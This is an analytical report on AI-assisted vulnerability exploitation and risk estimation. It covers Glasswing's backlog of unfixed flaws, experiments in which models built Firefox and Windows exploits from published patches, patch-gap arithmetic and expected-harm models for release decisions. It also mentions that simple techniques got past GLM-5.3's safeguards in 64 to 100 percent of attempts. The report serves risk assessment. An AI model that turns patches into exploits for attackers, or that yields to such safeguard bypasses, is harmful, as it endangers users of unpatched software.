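Many security practitioners argue that there were plenty of flaws long before Mythos Preview, and that the hard part is confirming, ranking and fixing them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like it. After the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, came to the same conclusion.

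Glasswing's results support this, although people often confuse two sets of figures. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many they had fixed. The low repair figures that critics quote come from Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws found in that scan. A post at Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, records the list's state on 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the entries again about five months after the project's launch.

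| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By the time of Garrity's count, all 1,596 reports made by 22 May were at least 90 days old. Even if all 421 fixes were for those reports, about three-quarters of the reports would still have had no known fix.

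Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic made about 950 reports in the roughly three and a half months between the two counts. At that pace, it would need about seven years to report the rest. It doesn't have to report them all, since many are minor and some will prove false, but people have to look at them to find out which ones are minor or false.

Mythos Preview's severity ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to repair first. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were that serious. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. He also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer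 tool curl, received five findings, of which three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, so his employer gains if buyers distrust the AI companies' own numbers. But anyone can easily see the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its results.

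Organisations that employ engineers to fix their own code have much less trouble patching it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers, by contrast, are often volunteers, and other companies are sending them reports too. Z.ai and Chinese security teams found another 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

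Attackers may not face the same limit. In the CyberGym search, described earlier, people examined 759 crashes and confirmed 9 zero-days. A defender who wants to fix all nine has to check every crash, but an attacker needs only one, and checking in random order would find the first real one after about 76 crashes on average. An attacker who works from a published fix can skip this checking because the maintainers have already confirmed the flaw.

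Attackers may also find the same flaws while the reports wait in a queue. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security researcher Himanshu Anand describes reporting a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, and he asks how many others found it but did not report it.

### Turning a fix into an exploit

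The opposing claim is that the difficulty of writing exploits held attackers back, and that AI has removed this limit. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that attackers used to need scarce experts to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 N-days, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

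The researchers tested how much of this work models could do alone. For each of the 18 Firefox fixes, a model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. It did not receive Mozilla's private bug report. A second test used 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs.

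The models first had to trigger the flaw and crash the software, then turn the crash into an exploit. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage of the Firefox test, and three per flaw in the Windows test.

| Model | Firefox: crash (of 18) | Firefox: exploit (of 18) | Windows: crash (of 21) | Windows: full control (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

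Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 Windows flaws unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it took full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the exploit bottleneck "has largely fallen away". This overstates their results, because the best model failed to build an exploit for more than half of the flaws. The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers also write that an operator now needs no special expertise, but they are experts themselves and used test software they had refined in earlier work.

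The results show that a model can cut weeks of work to hours for a substantial share of fixes. Attackers have begun to use models this way. According to Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits*, attackers used language models to work backwards from patches for PaperCut, a print-management program, and exploited the flaws those patches fixed in September 2026.

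Both sides can be right, because defenders are short of people to confirm and repair flaws, while many attackers were short of people to write exploits. A model that eases the attackers' shortage more than the defenders' makes the patch gap more dangerous, even if it finds no new flaws.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mythos Preview was not publicly available, so Anthropic's test could not show what ordinary attackers could do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment at the research organisation Epoch AI with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

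*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 information about one version of Firefox and access to the public code changes made after its release. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose flaws it could use, and combine them into a complete attack. This was harder than the task in Anthropic's Firefox test, where the models were told which change to study and did not have to get past the sandbox.

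The attack worked on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and the model took between 12 and 48 hours to develop it for each one. A Firefox user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

The published fixes gave GLM-5.3 only part of each attack. To escape the sandbox, the model used an unpublished flaw, which it found again in every run. The six successes are not independent results, because they all depended on that flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. An attacker who repeated the experiment on that version would need another way out of the sandbox, which might cost much more than $1,000 to find.

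The same approach failed on Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests, but the two results are compatible. Kumari reports that Anthropic told the model which flaws to use, so it did not have to pick useful fixes out of a long list of changes or find a missing part of the attack itself.

Epoch AI also worked under favourable conditions. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* points out that the researchers prepared the environment and set the conditions in advance, so the result does not mean that any user could repeat the attack. A criminal would have to build or buy a similar environment. The model's safeguards would be little obstacle, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

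As Lambert points out, the criminal would then have to get people to visit the page while using a vulnerable version of Firefox. The criminal would also have to keep security companies from blocking the page, find something valuable among the stolen files, and turn it into money. Lambert sees the experiment as a good example of how several things must go right before an exploit causes harm.

The attack would also expire quickly. If a fix became visible one day after a weekly release and shipped in the next one, an exploit that took half a day to two days to build would work for four to five and a half days before users could get the update, and longer against people who had not restarted their browsers. At $1,000 per weekly release, a criminal could keep an exploit current for about $52,000 a year, provided a way out of the sandbox was always available. That is well below the median ransom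 of $139,875 in Verizon's data, so the cost of the model would not deter a competent gang.

### How fast attackers and defenders were already moving

Several widely repeated statistics suggest that attackers were speeding up before these models appeared, while defenders were not.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation, Zero Day Clock | 2.3 years (2018) | 23 days (2025), 20 hours (April 2026) |
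| Average time to exploit, attributed to Mandiant | 63 days (2018) | Under 7 days (2025) |
| Median time to finish installing a patch, attributed to Verizon | 32 days | 43 days |

The first row comes from zerodayclock.com, as cited by IAPS. The site matches 3,529 vulnerabilities with exploits, using lists from CISA and VulnCheck. The other two rows come from The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, which cites the 2026 reports by Mandiant and Verizon.

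The first two rows differ by more than a factor of ten for 2018, so they almost certainly measure different things. The result depends heavily on when the count starts and ends. An analyst can start it when someone discloses the flaw or when the maker publishes a patch, and end it when exploit code appears or when someone uses that code in an attack. An average counted from the patch can be negative, because attackers use zero-days before a patch exists.

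Verizon's report gives the same fall as Mandiant, from 63 days to seven. Figures that match this closely more likely come from the same analysis than from two independent ones. If they do, Verizon's report doesn't independently confirm Mandiant's figures, although The Costa Rica News treats it as doing so.

The 20-hour figure is particularly doubtful, because nobody can yet know how long attackers will take to exploit the newest flaws. Suppose attackers always exploit half of all flaws after 10 days and the other half after 400 days. The true average is 205 days, but an analyst who looks at flaws disclosed a month ago sees only the ones exploited quickly and calculates an average of 10 days. If Zero Day Clock groups flaws by date of disclosure, some of the steep fall it shows comes from this effect.

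The time attackers take to exploit a vulnerability probably did fall, given how large the change is in Mandiant's figures. But most of the fall came before 2026, so models released this year cannot have caused that part of it. An estimate of marginal risk has to use the speed attackers had already reached as its baseline.

The median patching time rose from 32 to 43 days, and half of the cases took longer than the median. Subtracting Mandiant's seven days from 43 does not give a reliable gap of 36 days, because Mandiant's figure is an average and the two figures may cover different flaws.

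### From 10 days of exposure to 28

If exploit time and installation time both start when outsiders can first see the fix, the period in which a machine is exposed to a known exploit is:

exposure = installation time − exploit time

A company has no exposure if attackers take longer to write an exploit than the company takes to install the patch. If the company installs patches after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, it is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the exploit time to 2 days, exposure rises to 28 days, almost three times as long.

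A second, even faster model adds much less exposure. If it writes exploits in an hour, exposure rises from 28 days to just under 30, whereas the first model added 18 days. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, already builds some exploits in 12 to 48 hours, so a later release that is only faster adds little exposure to the flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit.

A later release can add much more risk by exploiting flaws that existing models cannot than by exploiting the same flaws faster. Suppose that software makers publish 100 fixes a month and that existing models can exploit 40 of the fixed flaws within two days. If each of those flaws then stays exposed for 28 days, the total exposure is 1,120 days. A model that exploited the same 40 flaws instantly would add 80 days, while one that could exploit 80 flaws within two days would add 1,120. A model that could do to Chrome what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox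 would therefore matter more than one that attacked Firefox in half the time.

More days of exposure do not necessarily lead to more attacks, because a gang that already has more victims than it can handle gains little when the same companies stay exposed for longer.

Subtracting the exploit time from the average installation time can also miss most of the exposure. Suppose that four-fifths of machines install a fix after 3 days and the rest after 90, and that the exploit time is 20 days. The fast machines are not exposed at all and the slow ones are exposed for 70 days, so the average exposure is 14 days. The average installation time is 20.4 days, so the subtraction gives less than half a day. If the exploit time falls to 2 days, the average exposure rises to 18.4 days, and the slow machines account for 96 percent of it.

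### What automated patching can change

Installing patches faster can cancel the effect of faster exploits. In the example where the company takes 30 days to install patches, it would have to install them within 12 days to get back to the 10 days of exposure it had before the model arrived. If it installed them automatically within 3 days, it would be exposed for just one day.

Some systems are already close to this. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically offers a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. With an exploit time of two days, a computer that waited for the forced restart would be exposed for nine days. Microsoft could shorten the schedule, but companies stagger updates so that they can stop if a faulty one starts breaking machines, and a faster rollout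 would leave them less time to notice the problem.

Automatic installation can't protect users until an update is released. If a fix becomes visible 19 days before its release and attackers need two days to write the exploit, even users who install updates automatically are exposed for 17 days. Weekly releases would reduce this to at most five days. Epoch AI therefore recommends that software makers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them into one attack.

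AI can also help write patches, as it did for Anthropic's business customers. This shortens the time an attacker has to find the same flaw independently. But someone still has to check that each patch works and does not break anything else, and a volunteer with hundreds of AI-written patches to review may not finish much sooner.

Owners of old and specialised equipment would benefit least from faster patches. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have to run without interruption, and many accept updates only from the manufacturer. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by TXOne Networks, which sells security for industrial equipment. Only 15 percent of them installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half said they lacked people or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their operations. Automation could help with the lack of people, but a water plant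 that cannot restart its controllers until the next maintenance period would still have to wait until then to install a patch.

A small firm that keeps its email and accounts in a cloud service benefits from faster patching without doing anything, because the provider installs the fixes. But if the firm also runs its own server, with software that a contractor set up years ago, it may have nobody who knows that a fix exists. Hospitals and public utilities can have the same problem on a larger scale.

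Some devices will never get another patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Patching other products faster can put these devices at greater risk. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its current router and an older model contains the same code, attackers can learn from the fix how to break into the older one. The older router's owner can only replace it, disconnect it from the internet, or put other protection in front of it.

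## Putting the added risk into numbers

A release can raise harm by attracting more attackers, letting each of them attack more often, making attacks more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging. Analysts usually combine these effects by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The table applies the formula to an invented case, extortion against mid-sized companies in one country.

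| What attackers have | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 2.0% | $1m | $20m |
| Models already available | 110 | 14 | 2.4% | $1m | About $37m |
| The new model as well | 120 | 15 | 2.5% | $1m | $45m |

AI raises expected harm by $25 million a year in total, but the release accounts for only about $8 million of that.

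The release raises the number of attackers by 9 percent, their attempts by 7 percent and their chance of success by 4 percent. These small increases multiply, so together they raise harm by 22 percent. A developer who looked at each change separately might dismiss all of them.

The $8 million is also sensitive to small errors, because it is a small difference between two larger totals. If the chance of success with existing models is 2.2 percent, the release adds $11 million, and if it is 2.6 percent, the release adds $5 million. An error that changes both totals in the same proportion affects the comparison less. If each successful attack costs $2 million, the release adds $16 million, but that is still a 22 percent increase. Analysts therefore do better to estimate how much the release changes each factor than to estimate the two totals separately and subtract.

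### Ransomware losses in a world without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to nine kinds of attack. The work came from SaferAI, a research organisation, and followed the six steps in its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

The researchers described each scenario by its attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who can spend up to $1,000 on an operation to the top units of leading states. The scenarios include phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage against arms makers. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the average of the nine results would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

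They then estimated the losses in a world where attackers have no AI or get nothing useful from it. For ransomware against small companies, they assumed ten gangs of about ten people, each gang attempting 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The researchers put the chance of moving through the victim's network at 65 percent and the chance of collecting its files at 90 percent, and all the steps together succeed 6.4 percent of the time. Each success costs about $0.8 million, which gives:

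10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers assumed that 30 percent of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which averages out to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000, so measuring harm by ransom payments alone would miss about four-fifths of it.

Murray and colleagues checked these figures against what is known about the ransomware business. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which the researchers found plausible for experienced criminals. If every known ransomware affiliate earned that much, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. This check covers only the ransoms, so the estimate of recovery costs could still be badly wrong.

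Nine of the steps in this scenario can fail. If a model made each of them 5 percent more likely to succeed, in relative terms, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 6.4 to 9.9 percent.

### From a benchmark score to a gang's success rate

The researchers next used two benchmarks to relate a model's test scores to each factor. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. The researchers asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had full use of a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

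Real models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result on record at the time was five of 47 tasks solved, including some of the hardest. The researchers treated this as equivalent to a model that could solve the 14 easiest tasks.

Some links between the tests and the crimes are also weak. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The researchers tied the size of ransoms to Cybench because its cryptography tasks are somewhat relevant to how well a gang can encrypt files, but they thought ransoms might not depend much on what either benchmark measures.

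The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second set. This procedure, a form of the Delphi method, is slow. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

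To combine the estimates, the researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the average of the curve depends on its lowest value a, its likeliest value m and its highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The average can differ a good deal from the best guess. In the invented case, suppose an expert's best guess is that 120 attackers would use the new model, with a low estimate of 80 and a high estimate of 280. The average is 140, which raises expected harm from $45 million to $52.5 million.

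A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is when every factor is uncertain at once.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent once the computer has picked an expert. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modellers accept that this is a limitation, since attackers who find an attack profitable will probably launch more of them. They left out links between factors because experts would have had to estimate more numbers. Leaving them out can understate expected harm. Suppose the country in the invented case has either 60 attackers who do $0.5 million of harm per success or 180 who do $1.5 million, with equal probability. The averages are still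 120 attackers and $1 million, but expected harm is $56 million rather than $45 million, because the higher number of attackers coincides with the greater harm per success.

### A two-hundredfold range

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers give these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
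| Best models of late 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

With the models of late 2025, the high estimate of the average yearly loss is about 200 times the low one. This range reflects uncertainty about the average, so it would remain even if losses were the same every year. Much of it comes from uncertainty about basic facts, such as the number of gangs (about 4 to 58) and the chance that an attack succeeds (0.4 to 15 percent).

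Murray and colleagues find that average losses in this scenario are higher with AI than without it. The most likely loss with AI, $103 million, is almost the same as the baseline estimate of $102 million without it, but the two figures are not comparable. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very skewed distribution whose average is much higher.

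Estimated risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios. It rises most for phishing by amateurs, according to the simulated experts, because the models of late 2025 could already research victims and write personalised emails. That is plausible, but this estimate, the largest effect in the study, relies on simulated experts and on benchmarks that do not test deception. None of the four factors accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker is not the main factor in any of them.

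In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seems to reduce losses. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction is an artefact. The original estimates had long tails of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ranges. If the most likely value stays at 100 but the range shrinks from 50–400 to 80–120, the average falls from about 142 to 100, which makes attackers seem 29 percent less effective.

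### Can a language model replace the panel?

Ransomware against small companies is the only case for which both people and simulated experts gave estimates. Their probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average and never more than 15 percent apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These differences also multiply, so if three quantities were each 70 percent lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. In the study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in losses was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

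The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human panel did, perhaps because all five were the same model with different instructions. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, although they were told that it could also solve all the easier ones. A second round of answers did not improve the estimates. The estimates also did not reflect how much more uncertain the human panel became about capabilities that did not yet exist.

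The human experts also made odd mistakes. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The panel had only nine volunteers, and nobody knows the right answers, so the comparison can show whether the simulation resembles the panel but not whether either is accurate.

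*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulation because a language model can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, researchers can repeat them, and a new set takes little time when the threat changes. This makes simulation useful for finding out which factors matter most. But it does worst at estimating the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, which largely determine the total risk from a release, so people still need to estimate those.

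Human panels can be larger when they answer fewer questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities. A single question about the outcome is much easier to answer than 50 about its parts, but it reveals less about why two experts disagree.

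### Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated losses for a specific model. They wanted a common measure for AI companies' differing danger thresholds. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided that cost among five tiers of attackers.

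| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Added at the level of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | $120bn | $26.4bn |
| AT2 | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small companies | $140bn | $23.3bn |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| AT4 | Zero-day and supply-chain attacks | $60bn | $0.2bn |
| AT5 | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole nation | $30bn | $0.01bn |

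The added harm comes from extra attacks. For each type of attack, the researchers chose a fraction q, the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible relative to the number without AI:

added harm = q × attempts without AI × success rate of the extra attempts × harm per success

The phishing estimate is based on assumptions of 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20 percent more with it, a 12 percent success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of harm per success. This gives $19.2 billion of added harm a year. The estimate for all types of attack together is $67.9 billion for a model like Mythos Preview with public access.

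The researchers chose most of these values themselves and write that nobody should base a release decision on them. They also set the number of attempts, success rates and harms without AI so that the total would be $500 billion. The finding that unskilled attackers cause most of the added harm therefore follows from their choices.

The formula also leaves out the added damage from attackers who would have struck anyway but now succeed more often. The calculation assumes, for example, that phishing succeeds 10 percent of the time without AI and 12 percent of the time in the extra attempts. If existing attackers in the lowest three tiers achieved the higher rates too, they would add $96.5 billion, more than doubling the total to $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound because it ignores defenders, but leaving out existing attackers' gains makes the figure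 lower.

Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as evidence about the model because current models solve about 93 percent of it. That score also means that, for the factors Murray and colleagues linked to Cybench, a model that solves the hardest tasks is no longer far off. Anterola and colleagues instead used results from AISI's simulated corporate network. In AISI's later evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. Anterola and colleagues used 60 percent as the success rate of extra attacks on large companies.

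The simulated network had no defenders, unlike real companies. When the researchers multiplied the estimated chances of success at each step of such an attack, they got an overall chance of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the earlier figure. They acknowledge that the two estimates conflict but don't resolve the difference. With the lower figure, attacks on large companies would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

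### The billion-dollar benchmark

Anterola and colleagues compared the added harm with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. They assumed that publishing the weights would double the harm from public access and that other conditions would reduce it.

| Release condition | If cybercrime costs $100bn | $500bn | $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
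| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted users only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Developer's staff only | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn |

Each figure rises in proportion to the assumed cost of cybercrime, but the conclusion about public access would hold even if that cost included only the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024. The added harm would still be about $2.3 billion.

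The conclusion that vetted access would keep the expected harm below $1 billion is less certain. Under the central estimate, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 percent of the harm expected from public access. In the table, the researchers assume that vetting prevents more than 99 percent, without measurements of how often criminals pass the checks or take over a legitimate account. If vetted access led to about three times as much harm as they assume, it would also exceed $1 billion.

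The benchmark also doesn't match the estimates well, because the law's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes. A million stolen accounts with losses of $1,000 each would reach $1 billion without any incident that a legislator would recognise as a catastrophe.

### How much of that comes from the release

Both papers measure total uplift, although Murray and colleagues call it marginal risk. The $67.9 billion is therefore not an estimate of what releasing Mythos Preview would have added in April 2026.

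Anterola and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate of the added risk. By their method, a public model that never completes the network attack adds $49.9 billion a year, and one at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, adds $55.9 billion. Mythos Preview therefore adds $18 billion a year more than the weaker model and $12 billion more than GPT-5.5. The $18 billion figure suits Anthropic's decision on 7 April, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.5 until 23 April. For a decision after that release, the $12 billion figure is more suitable if attackers could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

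The $1 billion benchmark is also a poor test for a release. The $49.9 billion estimate is for a model that cannot finish the attack, yet it is about fifty times the benchmark. Almost any public model would therefore fail the test, including one that adds nothing to what attackers already have. The researchers' proposed threshold, however, does not depend on the dollar figures. It calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete the network attack at all.

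The marginal figure is much more sensitive than the total. The table shows how much risk Mythos Preview adds compared with GPT-5.5, depending on the cost of cybercrime and which AISI result the analyst uses.

| Mythos Preview's completed attacks | If cybercrime costs $100bn | $500bn | $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (later evaluation) | $2.4bn | $12bn | $24bn |
| 3 of 10 (April) | $0.6bn | $3bn | $6bn |

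Three more successes in ten attempts raise the result fourfold, and the lowest figure is below the benchmark. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's two successes are compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent, and six successes with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap, so the two models could have been equally good at this task.

The subtraction assumes that Mythos Preview gives the two lowest tiers no more help than earlier models did. If the model made phishing or common malware even slightly more effective, the added harm could be large, because these tiers account for more than half of all harm in the calculation.

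### Rare and very large losses

A yearly average can hide the disasters that matter most. Suppose the country in the invented case also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a worm that causes $10 billion of damage. That adds $10 million a year to expected harm. If the release doubled the chance to 1 in 500, it would add another $10 million, more than the $8 million from ordinary extortion. This increase would not appear in the loss figures in 499 years out of 500.

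Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably includes rare, extreme losses, which experts find hard to judge. They asked experts for a range around the average, not for the chance of a disaster. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount. The panel on biological risk answered this kind of question. Murray and colleagues' method also cannot cover an entirely new form of attack, because it starts from the record of existing ones.

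Anterola and colleagues include attacks on infrastructure and whole nations but assume that AI hardly helps with them. They give the extra attempts a success rate of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for today's attackers, reasoning that these operations need rare access and long-term stealth. Together the two types add less than $10 million a year. If the extra attempts succeeded as often as existing ones, they would add $600 million. That is under 1 percent of the headline estimate of $67.9 billion, but a government deciding whether to allow a release would want to know about it.

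### What defenders gain

Neither central estimate counts how AI helps defenders. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues calculated that the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if defenders' use of AI cancelled half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of that harm.

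Only protection that depends on the release affects its marginal risk. Defenders already use other models to filter email and repair software, and they would continue to do so without the new one. The two lowest tiers cancel out in the subtraction above, so stronger protection there would not change the $12 billion, though better defence of large companies would.

A release can reduce expected harm if it helps defenders enough. Suppose that the release in the invented case also helps companies find and fix their flaws, so that attacks succeed 2.0 percent of the time instead of 2.5. Expected harm is then $36 million, about $1 million less than without the release. At a success rate of about 2.05 percent, the release would leave expected harm unchanged. Two analysts who agree on how much the release helps attackers could therefore disagree about whether it is harmful overall, because of an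 unmeasured difference of half a percentage point in the success rate.

### What others need in order to check an estimate

Critics cannot check a total on its own, so an analyst should publish the value of every factor with and without the release, along with a dated list of the models that attackers have in the baseline. The $12 billion and $3 billion figures could be derived from Anterola and colleagues' work only because they published their individual assumptions.

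The analyst should also state whether each value comes from incident records, a test, a panel or their own judgement. A test result should come with the test conditions, including the token budget. On AISI's network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, so a model that fails at one budget may succeed at a higher one. A panel's estimate should come with the number of panel members, whether any were simulated, and the questions they answered.

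The analyst should also state whether the figures are averages or most likely values, which factors are correlated, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how the estimate treats defenders and disasters. If the result depends mainly on one or two of these choices, the analyst should show how different choices would change it.

The nuclear industry went through a similar change. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the first large study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism when it appeared in 1975, and the American regulator partly rejected it four years later. But because the study stated its assumptions, critics could attack particular data and modelling choices, and later studies could correct them.

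Publishing the separate factors also makes an estimate easier to test against events. The invented case predicts 45 successful attacks a year with the release and 37 without it. If attacks occur independently, chance alone moves such a count by about seven from year to year, so a single year's count could not show which prediction was right. The case also predicts 1,800 attempts a year with the release and 1,540 without it. Chance would move those counts by only about 40, so investigators who could count attempts reliably could tell much sooner which prediction was right.

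## Checking the estimate against real attacks

By mid-November 2026, investigators had documented several attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. These attacks show that AI helps real attackers, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk that any single release adds.

### What would show that a release added harm

An analyst who blames a release for harm needs evidence that attacks changed after its date, evidence that the attackers used that model, and a reason to think that no available substitute would have served them as well. Without the last of these, the evidence may show only that attackers preferred the new model. If investigators know which attacks involved the model, they can estimate:

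added harm = the sum, over those attacks, of harm × (1 − chance that the attack would have happened anyway)

Suppose attackers use a new model in 100 attacks that each cause $1 million of harm. If each attack had a 95 percent chance of happening anyway with another model, the release added an expected $5 million of the $100 million total.

Investigators seldom know which model an attacker used. A model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with its developer, and they can rarely tell from malicious code what wrote it. Saxe, who argued that general agents matter more than bug finders, told ChinaTalk that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI. He knew of no American government body that tracks the risk. Developers of closed models can search their own logs, so closed models are probably over-represented among the published cases.

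Victims also discover attacks late. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. At that median, an organisation breached on 31 August would not notice until 31 December.

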